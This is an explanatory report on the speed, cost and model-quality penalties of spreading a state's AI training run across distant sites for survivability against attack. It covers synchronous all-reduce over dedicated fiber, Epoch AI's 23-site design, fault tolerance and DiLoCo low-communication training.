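# The efficiency cost of dispersed AI training: race speed against survivability

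## Why a state might spread an AI training run across many sites

Dispersed training means training one AI model at several distant sites under a single owner or government. Concentrated training keeps all the chips on one data center campus. Companies have mostly preferred the single campus, which is simpler to run and usually faster. Where they do train across several sites, it is mainly because few places can supply enough electricity. A government that treats advanced AI as a matter of national security has another reason to consider dispersal, because a rival can stop a concentrated project by attacking one place. Whether dispersal is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the project and how much of the project would survive an attack.

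### How a training run uses many chips

A large language model is a set of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them in small steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, from the AI company Hugging Face, divides each step into three parts. First, the chips run a sample of text through the model and measure its errors. They then work backward through the model to compute the gradient, a set of numbers, one per parameter, that show which way and how strongly to move each parameter to reduce the errors. Finally, an optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the parameters. The next step starts from the updated parameters, so a developer cannot run different steps at different sites at the same time.

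A batch is the text that the chips process in one step, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Recent models usually use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. A small batch yields a noisy gradient, but beyond some size, adding more text wastes computation because it barely improves the gradient. This limits how far a developer can reduce the number of steps by making each one bigger. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed about 235,000 updates to train its V3 model.

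To share out the work within a step, developers use data parallelism. They load a full copy of the model, a replica, onto each of several groups of chips and give every replica a different part of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient from its own part. The replicas then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce and all apply the same update, so they remain identical. If replica *i* handles a fraction *p*ᵢ of the batch and finds the gradient *g*ᵢ, the combined gradient is

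*g* = *p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*g*ₙ

Apart from rounding, this is the gradient that a single machine would have computed from the whole batch. As long as the replicas exchange gradients at every step, the distance between them therefore affects how long the exchange takes but not the finished model.

That is why the chips normally sit together. Chips can go on computing while gradients travel, so the exchange costs little if it takes less time than the computation. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, turns this into a condition:

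*B* / *X* > *C* / *W*

Here *B* is the number of tokens in the batch, *X* the number of chips, *C* the calculations a chip performs per second and *W* the bandwidth of its link to the others. Computing time grows with the number of tokens each chip receives, but exchange time stays the same because the gradient has one value per parameter, regardless of batch size. For Google's TPU v5p chip, on the fast links inside a cluster, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip. Suppose 10,000 of these chips each had to exchange gradients over links a hundred times slower. Each would need 255,000 tokens per step to stay busy, which would require a batch of 2.55 billion tokens, more than forty times the top of Hugging Face's range. With a normal batch, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for the exchange to finish.

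Other ways of dividing the work tolerate distance even less. Training a model takes several times more memory than storing it. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a single TPU v5p can hold at most about 9 billion parameters in training, so any larger replica must be split across several chips. In tensor parallelism, the chips split the matrices inside each layer. They must exchange intermediate results before and after each block of calculations, and they can't start the next calculation until the results arrive. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips and needs much less traffic, but *PowerScale* (2026), a study of training across data centers, rates it as inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks and favors data parallelism.

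The natural way to split a training run across sites is therefore between replicas. Each site keeps at least one whole replica, its chips combine their gradients locally, and only the site's total crosses the long-distance link. That traffic is still heavy, since even moderately large networks can require an exchange of hundreds of megabytes every few seconds, according to *ScaleAcross* (2026), and the all-reduce is very sensitive to irregular delays on long-distance lines. Splitting the run this way also helps it survive an attack, because every site holds a complete copy of the model and losing one site reduces only the computing power.

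### The argument that rivals would attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for expecting an attack. It describes a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it.

Their argument begins with the danger that a large lead in AI poses to everyone who does not have it. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop new weapons faster than others could answer them and even undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defense of the idea, think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and a lead of months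 becomes overwhelming. Rivals would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of such a system, so they have reason for alarm whether the project succeeds or fails, and promises of peaceful use would not reassure them.

AI infrastructure is easier to attack than to defend. Attacks can range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a single national project in a desert compound would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack. They estimate that burying data centers would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

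"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals will sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance because they have a strong motive and an easy method, and that a state which foresees this has reason not to make one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disabling the project before it succeeds, so it works only while the project remains fragile. Critics doubt that states would see a threat in time, agree on what justifies sabotage, or be deterred by the prospect of it. Even so, the location of a government's chips matters as long as the government thinks an attack is possible.

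The MAIM argument is weakest on how much defense would slow a project, which matters to a state deciding whether to disperse a training run. Hendrycks and Khoja write that protecting AI projects in the near term would "trade off heavily with competitiveness", but they don't estimate how much. The figures for burial don't cover dispersal. If dispersal set a project back by a year, few states in a close race would accept it. If the delay were a week or two, physical attack would be a weaker check on a racing state than proponents of MAIM assume.

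### Dispersal, hardening and concealment

Dispersal reduces what an attacker gains by destroying any one site. It does not make the site harder to destroy, as hardening does, or hide it, as concealment does.

The limits of hardening have been a concern since Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defense among the available measures. All are costly, and they may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. An attacker can also take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, without destroying the building.

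Concealment looks even less promising. Brookings describes data centers as costly to conceal. The AI news outlet Transformer reported in 2025, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that each site in a dispersed frontier project would still be too big to keep secret, and that sites small enough to escape notice would need so much fiber-optic cable between them that the construction would reveal them. The article is about regulators tracking AI companies, but a foreign intelligence service with satellites would look for much the same signs. A cautious planner would assume that the rival knows where every site is.

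A state can combine these measures, though each site needs its own air defenses. Dispersal improves survivability, the share of a project's capacity and progress that remains usable after an attack, mainly against physical strikes. If sites average their gradients at every step, a saboteur who penetrates one site can spread corrupted gradients to the others. Every site also holds the weights, so a thief needs to steal them from only one. A chip blockade cuts off supply to all the sites, and sites that share a power grid or fiber route may fail together.

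### The choice and its costs

A state might spread a training run across many sites to lose less if rivals attack, even though the run would take longer if they didn't. Suppose a run needs 100 days on one campus or 105 days across ten equal sites, and a strike destroys one site when the run is half done. The concentrated project has no chips left, and even with a copy of its weights stored elsewhere, it must find or build another cluster before it can continue. The dispersed project continues with nine-tenths of its capacity and finishes on about day 111. The example assumes that the attacker hits only one site, the links among the other nine still work, speed falls in proportion to the chips lost, and nobody repairs the damage.

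The five days in that example represent lost throughput, the amount of training computation a project completes per unit of time. Chips do less work per day when they have to wait for gradients from distant sites. Long-distance links also add points of failure, and a run that stops more often loses time even if each exchange is quick.

Developers can cut the waiting by letting each site take many steps on its own before it exchanges results with the others, but the finished model may then be worse than one from a concentrated run with the same computation. The replicas drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them no longer reproduces what a single machine would have done. This quality penalty can be expressed as time, based on the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a dispersed run needs 1.2 times the computation to match the concentrated result, a 100-day run becomes a 120-day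 run on the same chips at the same throughput. A project can suffer both waiting and a quality penalty, so a developer who reports only that the chips stayed busy has left out the second loss.

Dispersal also costs money for fiber, switching equipment, and the duplicated staff and facilities of many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, suggests that the network need not be a large expense. In their hypothetical design for a very large run over dedicated fiber, dispersal lengthens training by at most 5% and adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

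Spreading a training run across many sites could lengthen or shorten construction. Each site needs its own permits and skilled labor, and the project may have to deal with several sets of regulators. But a single huge campus needs a very large grid connection. Epoch AI notes that in the United States, requests for connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and that larger loads take longer. The sites in Epoch AI's own design draw 300 to 800 megawatts each, so splitting a project into pieces of that size does not by itself avoid the long wait. The time savings come from placing the sites beside power plants that already have spare capacity. For a state in a race, a month's delay in opening the sites reduces its lead over its nearest rival by as much as a month's delay in training.

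### Who already trains across sites

Large developers have already accepted some of these drawbacks. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center, although neither company has published the distances between them. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Microsoft is linking campuses in different regions.

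Kryś and colleagues expect the shortage of power to push more companies to spread training across sites. Epoch AI forecasts that the power needed for the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. When Sevilla and Troynikov looked for US gas plants with spare capacity, the best location they found had about 0.8 gigawatts available. The two still expect companies to choose the largest single sites they can get and disperse only if they must.

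This record shows that dispersed training works for leading models. It is weaker evidence about survivability, since a company looking for electricity has no reason to keep its sites far enough apart to count as separate targets. Nearby buildings may share a substation, and one attack could disable them all.

Much of the published work on training over long distances concerns volunteers and small firms that pool their computers over the internet. Terminology varies between sources. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for one coordinator with many sites and "decentralised" for community projects without one, while Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models of the time. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second.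 At that speed, training DeepSeek V3 would take some 5,000 years if the sites exchanged full gradients at every step.

Pooled projects on the internet must also cope with mismatched machines that come and go, and with contributors who may cheat. A government that owns all its sites can install the same chips at each, vet the staff, and lay its own fiber. Results from these projects help in judging algorithms that reduce communication, which a state could adopt, but they are little help in estimating how fast a state could train over a purpose-built network.

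## Keeping distant sites in step over dedicated fiber: the cost in time and money

A state can spread a training run across distant sites without changing the training algorithm, as long as all the sites combine their gradients before any starts the next step. Engineers call this synchronous training. The sites can differ in size. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, give the example of a campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000, where the smaller campus processes about three-quarters as much of each batch as the larger one.

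Keeping distant sites in step does not make the finished model worse. It only makes training take longer and requires the state to spend money on a network fast enough to keep the delay short.

### How the sites combine their gradients

Developers use a hierarchical all-reduce to keep traffic on the long-distance links low. The chip company NVIDIA describes it as a sequence of three operations. Suppose two sites have 1,000 chips each, and every chip has computed a gradient for the whole model.

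1. Within each site, the chips add up their gradients and divide the total among themselves. Each chip ends up with the site's sum for one-thousandth of the parameters.
2. Each chip exchanges its thousandth with a partner chip at the other site, and both add the two sums together.
3. Within each site, the chips pass the finished pieces around until every chip has the full gradient.

Only the second operation uses the long-distance link, which carries one gradient's worth of data in each direction instead of a thousand. According to NVIDIA's *NCCL Deep Dive*, the company's communication software also arranges the chips so that data crosses between sites as few times as possible, and can spread the crossings over many machines so that no single network card slows the rest.

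Because the backward pass produces the gradients for the last layer first, a site can send those while it works on earlier layers. If the computing in a step takes *T* seconds and the exchange takes *S* seconds, the run becomes longer by a fraction of at most *S*/*T*, and by less when the two overlap. The exchange time is roughly

*S* = *D*/*v* + *M*/*W*

where *D* is the length of the path, *v* the speed of light in fiber (about 200,000 km per second), *M* the amount of data and *W* the bandwidth. A state can shrink the second term by laying more fiber. It can do little about the first, although light travels about 50% faster in hollow-core fiber than in ordinary glass.

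### What tests have measured

The most direct public evidence is a test that NVIDIA reported in 2025. Its engineers trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then again with half of those GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back. The split system kept over 96% of the single-site throughput. At that rate, a 100-day run would take about 104 days. Utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that goes into training, fell from 51% to 49%.

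NVIDIA sells the chips and networking equipment for such systems, so it has an interest in a good result. It did not publish the bandwidth between the two sites, which makes it hard to judge what a state would have to build to match the figure. The test was also small compared with the runs of leading developers, who now train on 100,000 chips or more.

A simulation found a much larger slowdown at the same distance. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) modeled two sites training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs. Below 10 km, nearly all the communication could take place while the chips were computing. At 1,000 km, training took about 26 times as long on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but only about 4 times as long on the older A100, which computes more slowly and so leaves gradients more time to travel.

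The likeliest reason for the gap is that the simulated sites exchanged gradients layer by layer and ran into the delay of distance again and again. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller version of the simulation hardly helped. Since NVIDIA's engineers lost only 4% over a real 1,000 km, the factor of 26 looks like the price of a badly suited communication schedule and not a limit set by physics. (The simulation's authors work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and part of their purpose was to compare hollow-core fiber with the ordinary kind.)

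Google's multi-site runs for Gemini 2.5 were also synchronous and used multiple groups of 8,960 chips, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives their goodput as 93%, compared with 97% for the earlier and smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Goodput accounts for time lost to failures but not time chips spend waiting for gradients in a normal step, so neither figure measures how much distance slows training. Epoch AI also suspects that the buildings were near each other.

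### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Nobody has published a test of synchronous training across twenty or more distant sites. The best guide is Epoch AI's set of calculations for a hypothetical design, which places 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to train a 72-trillion-parameter model on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Only 4 trillion of the parameters would be active for any one token, but the sites would have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion.

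| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 190 milliseconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
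| Time per synchronization | sending time + travel time | about 220 milliseconds |
| Largest possible slowdown | 220 milliseconds ÷ 4.8 seconds | 4.6% |

Epoch AI rounds this up to a limit of 5 extra days in a 100-day run. The estimate is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the chips sit idle during the whole exchange.

Distance causes little of the delay. Doubling the ring to 9,600 km would add 24 milliseconds per step, or half a day over the whole run, so a state could place its sites hundreds of kilometers apart without losing much more time.

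Bandwidth matters more. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies could soon reach about 5 petabits per second between campuses in one region, but only about 1 petabit per second between regions. At 1 petabit per second, if the rest of the design stayed the same, each exchange would take about 1.2 seconds, and together the exchanges could add up to 25 days.

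The result also depends on a batch size that no one has tried. Epoch AI extrapolated the figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research on smaller runs, whereas DeepSeek V3's batches reached 63 million. Suppose 63 million were the most that a developer could use without wasting computation. The same run would then need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and the exchanges could add almost 80 days. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the signals' travel time alone could add 9 days. Exchanges would delay current runs less because their steps are longer. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report steps of about 20 seconds at Meta, which a 220-millisecond exchange would lengthen by about 1%. That percentage grows as a state adds chips, because more chips shorten the computing in each step but not the exchange.

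Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, prefer pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers at different sites and avoids sending full gradients between them. They argue that it especially suits models like the one in Epoch AI's design, whose many specialized parts produce a great many gradients to exchange. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested the approach on 64 Huawei chips at three sites with links of 120 km, and cut the time per step by up to 9% compared with a standard pipeline schedule. But each site in a pipeline holds only part of the model, so if one is lost, the others cannot train. A state that disperses for fear of attack has good reason to pay for the extra bandwidth and keep a full replica at every site.

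### What the network costs

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Laying fiber underground costs around $53,000 per km, and the 120 fiber pairs and their casing add $6,700 per km, for a total of roughly $290 million over 4,800 km. The other $120 million would pay for about 240 switches at each of the 23 sites. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers about $150 billion. Since most of the fiber cost is for digging, a state could lay spare capacity cheaply. Patel and colleagues estimate that 1,000 fiber pairs cost only slightly more to install than 200.

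Epoch AI's $410 million estimate does not include transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that an 800-gigabit transceiver with a range of over 2 km costs more than ten times as much as a short-range one. Each 6-petabit link would need 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate.

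Epoch AI's estimate for amplifiers also looks too low. Light fades in fiber and needs amplifying every 60 to 100 km. Epoch AI leaves amplifiers out of its total but expects them to add no more than $4.8 million. With amplifiers every 80 km on 120 fiber pairs, the ring would need at least 7,200 of them, which leaves less than $700 for each.

Dai and colleagues consider dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they are so expensive and so often idle. In Epoch AI's design, the links would carry gradients only about 4% of the time. The objection is serious for a company training a medium-sized model, but less serious for a government already spending $240 billion on buildings and servers. The network would cost under $4 billion including transceivers, or less than 2% of the total.

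### Permits, flexibility and power

Getting permits may be harder than paying for the fiber. The route would cross many state lines, and Epoch AI expects permitting to be complex. The sites cannot train one model together until the links between them are finished, so a dispute over one stretch could delay the whole project.

Saving progress, scheduling work and synchronizing would also be harder with the chips in 23 places. Running the system is already demanding on one campus. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing engineer, writes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that very large runs produce errors no one has seen before, so teams of specialists have to watch them around the clock.

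A state that disperses its training also has fewer training methods to choose from. Tensor parallelism has to stay within a single site, and Chen and colleagues consider expert parallelism, which puts a model's specialized parts on different chips, also unsuitable for links between data centers. A single campus can use any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that don't. If researchers found a better training method that needed constant communication among all the chips, the dispersed state could use it only within individual sites, and the largest site in Epoch AI's design has about 8% of the total power. Epoch AI notes that training has recently shifted toward synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning, which need less communication, but accepts that a new technique could reverse this trend.

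A state may still be able to open several smaller sites sooner than one enormous campus. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if those centers cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. That spare power is scattered across the country. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some locations could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work". Building a private supply of several gigawatts would also be difficult, because it would require something like a large new gas pipeline.

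Epoch AI does not estimate how many months a state would save, but even a modest head start would outweigh the slowdown for a long time. Suppose the dispersed sites open 60 days before a campus with the same number of chips, and each of their runs takes 105 days instead of 100. The campus would catch up only after twelve consecutive runs, almost three and a half years after the dispersed sites opened. The example makes dispersal look better than it would in practice because it assumes that the campus does no training until it is complete, whereas developers usually open large campuses in stages.

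The advantage also depends on the country. The highest-capacity US transmission lines carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, while some lines in countries such as China and India carry more than 10. A government that can already deliver that much power to one place saves less construction time by spreading training across several sites.

### When a site or link fails

*SPARe* (2026), a study of fault tolerance in very large clusters, explains that in ordinary synchronous training no step can finish unless every replica delivers its gradient. Unless the operators can reconfigure the run, losing one site stops all the others, which is a serious weakness for a state expecting an attack. If each of 23 sites had an independent 1% chance of an outage on a given day, the chance of at least one outage that day would be 21%.

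Hardware failures can waste much of a training run's time even without an attack. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and restarting the whole system takes about 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. They wrote software that drops only the replica with the fault and lets the rest continue. When they deliberately shut down one of 12 replicas on a cluster of 98,000 GPUs, its loss and later return stalled the others for about 3 minutes in total. They calculate that productive time would rise to 80%. Google's system also keeps training when part of a cluster fails. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it loses only tens of seconds, then runs at about 97% of normal throughput until the failed part recovers.

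The same methods should let a run continue after losing a site, since each site holds at least one full replica. But neither company has published a test of this over long distances, and Meta's GPUs were in four nearby buildings.

*ScaleAcross* notes that when a link fails, standard routing software can take several seconds to detect the failure and find another path, about as long as a whole training step in Epoch AI's design. Faster detection software reacts within milliseconds. If the sites are connected in a ring, data can avoid a single break by going the other way around, but it would have to share the remaining fiber. In Epoch AI's design, that would roughly double the time for each exchange and raise the largest possible slowdown from about 5% to 9%. A second break elsewhere in the ring would split the sites into two disconnected groups, and training would stop in both until the operators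 set up at least one group to continue alone.

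## Synchronizing rarely over slower links: the cost in model quality

If a state cannot build links that are fast enough to exchange gradients at every step, its sites can synchronize less often. The number of steps between exchanges is the synchronization interval, *H*. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, an interval of 30 steps would cut the bandwidth needed from 6 petabits per second to about 0.2, roughly the capacity of the MAREA cable. Exchanges would take up about 6 of every 144 seconds, so the run would last about as long as before.

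The best published tests suggest that a project with eight replicas would need about a quarter more computation to make up for the model quality lost by synchronizing rarely.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a way of training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. Training proceeds in rounds:

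1. All the sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its replica for *H* steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the starting weights. Every site begins the next round from the result.

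If θ is the starting weights, θₘ the weights of replica *m* after *H* steps and *M* the number of replicas, the average difference is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / *M*

The simplest outer optimizer would replace θ with θ − Δ, which is just the average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total *v* of past changes, so that a weight moves further when successive rounds push it the same way:

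*v* ← μ*v* + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μ*v*)

Here μ sets how slowly old changes fade (0.9 is typical) and η sets the size of the update.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues used DiLoCo to train eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model, synchronizing every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. Data parallelism with the same computation and number of steps, but batches eight times the normal size, reached 15.30. A much slower run with normal batches and eight times as many steps, again with the same computation, reached 14.72.

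The researchers also found that perplexity improved as they increased the number of replicas from one to 16, but they let total data and computation grow with it. A state dividing a fixed number of chips among its sites needs a comparison in which total computation stays the same.

### Why more replicas make a worse model

The drift between replicas that train alone may not be the main cause of the quality penalty. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a 178-million-parameter model with a fixed amount of data and measured its loss, the average error in predicting the next token. With eight replicas and an interval of 30 steps, the loss was 2.5% higher than with data parallelism. When the replicas combined their weights after every single step, it was still 1.8% higher. With 64 replicas, the figures were 11.4% and 9.6%. (The single-step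 test used plain averaging with no momentum, so the comparison is not exact.)

This happens because AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's change according to the size of its recent gradients. Averaging the gradients and then applying AdamW, as data parallelism does, therefore gives a different result from applying AdamW at each site and averaging the changes. Each site also processes only part of the batch, so its gradients are noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, for a given total batch, more replicas mean more noise even with a simpler optimizer.

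At least in these small models, most of the penalty comes from the number of replicas, so a state that synchronized a little more often would still face most of it. To remove the penalty, the sites would have to go back to exchanging gradients at every step.

Sites with fast links between them could form a group that exchanges gradients at every step and counts as one replica. The groups would exchange weights with each other only occasionally. A state with 24 sites in four groups would lose only as much model quality as with four replicas, and every site would still hold a complete copy of the model.

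### Sending the model in fragments

The original version of DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst while the chips sit idle. The company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, so the chips were idle about 16% of the time.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to reduce the waiting and the traffic:

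- **Fragments.** They divided the model into groups of three layers and synchronized the groups at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, for example, the sites exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, which cuts the peak bandwidth by a factor of eight.
- **Overlap.** The chips continue training while a fragment travels. When the updated fragment arrives, each site blends it with its own newer version, usually by taking the average of the two.
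- **Lower precision.** The sites send each number with 4 bits instead of 32. The researchers found no loss of quality from this.

Delays of up to 10 steps between sending a fragment and using the result raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend no more than 5, because longer delays save little extra time. At the 20 seconds per step that Meta's engineers reported, 5 steps take 100 seconds, so the time a signal takes to cross a continent would hardly matter.

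In their largest test by amount of data, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Training with two replicas reached the same loss as data parallelism, 2.45, and exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. With four replicas, the loss was slightly higher, at 2.47.

The changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the overlap but without the fragments. Training became unstable and failed within about 900 steps.

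### How much bandwidth this saves

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates training for Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, with 26 seconds of computing per step. The table gives the bandwidth between sites, in gigabits per second, needed for the chips to spend 80%, 95% or 99% of their time computing.

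| Method | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 324 | 324 |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 10 | 72 | 184 | 268 |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 50 | 13 | 60 | 184 |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 100 | 7.5 | 34 | 127 |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 300 | 3 | 13 | 60 |

With plain DiLoCo, synchronizing a hundredth as often cuts the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95% of the time only about tenfold, because the chips must wait during each exchange. In data parallelism, most of the exchange can take place while the chips are computing. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the waiting. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model by Douillard and colleagues, it needed 1.1 gigabits per second to reach 95% with an interval of 100 steps, compared with 391 for data parallelism.

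The highest figure in the table, 324 gigabits per second, is low for a government, since one of the 800-gigabit transceivers priced in the network estimate could carry it. A state with its own fiber would therefore gain little from DiLoCo when training a model of this size. DiLoCo would be more useful for a far larger model, for a run with so many chips that each step took only a few seconds, or after an attack had damaged the state's network.

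### The measured loss of quality

Charles and colleagues also made the most thorough comparison with total computation held constant. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using data parallelism and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas, synchronizing DiLoCo every 30 steps. Every model received 20 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size for each combination, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences.

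| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

All the authors worked at Google, whose researchers developed DiLoCo. But Belilovsky and colleagues, who work elsewhere and used different training data, also measured a gap of 1.7% for eight replicas of a 512-million-parameter model.

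### Converting loss into computation

A gap of 1.1% sounds trivial, but developers have to add a great deal of computation to reduce loss even slightly. Charles and colleagues found that the loss *L* from data parallelism fell with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

*L* ∝ *N*^(−0.0953)

Training takes about 6*ND* calculations, where *D* is the number of tokens. Since they used 20 tokens per parameter, computation *C* was 120*N*², which gives

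*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.0477)

Doubling the computation therefore lowers the loss by only about 3%. The data-parallel results in Streaming DiLoCo imply almost the same exponent.

These formulas can turn a gap in loss into a compute-equivalent penalty. If a dispersed run ends with a loss *r* times that of a concentrated run, its computation must rise by a factor of about

*k* = *r*^(2/0.0953) ≈ *r*²¹

A gap of 1.1% gives *k* = 1.011²¹, or about 1.26, and a gap of 0.29% gives about 1.06. For example, a run that takes 100 days on one campus would take 126 days with eight replicas, assuming the same total number of chips, no time lost to waiting, and the same benefit from extra computation in both cases.

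By this measure, fast fiber is a much better choice where a state can build it, because synchronization would add at most 5 days in Epoch AI's design. At 1 petabit per second, it would add up to 25 days, about the same as the penalty for eight replicas.

Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches, an advantage these figures leave out. Their fit implies that the best batch size roughly doubles from one replica to eight. Larger batches don't reduce the total computation, but they could help a state with a very large number of chips keep them all busy.

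### Why Epoch AI's estimate is higher

Epoch AI looked at the same experiments and concluded that going from one node to eight is equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. This differs from the figure of 1.26 mainly because Epoch AI compares eight DiLoCo replicas with one DiLoCo replica, while the 1.26 figure compares eight replicas with data parallelism.

A single DiLoCo replica has no others to average with, but it still applies the outer optimizer every 30 steps. That alone lowered the loss by 0.4% at 2.4 billion parameters. Compared with this single replica, eight replicas have a 1.5% higher loss, and the penalty is about 1.36. Epoch AI does not show its calculation, but the rest of the difference may come from model size, since the same comparison at 550 million parameters gives a penalty of 1.52.

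Epoch AI's baseline is arguably fairer for a state choosing between one campus and several, because a single-campus project could use the outer optimizer too. Comparing with data parallelism shows how far dispersed training falls behind the usual method.

In what it calls a naive extrapolation, Epoch AI also estimates a penalty of 6 for 10,000 nodes, which follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Belilovsky and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty can rise much faster. The table shows their losses for the 512-million-parameter model with AdamW and an interval of 30 steps. The last column applies Charles and colleagues' exponent as an illustration, and it becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

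| Replicas | Increase in loss | Approximate compute-equivalent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| 32 | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| 64 | 8.9% | 6 |
| 96 | 11.8% | 10 |

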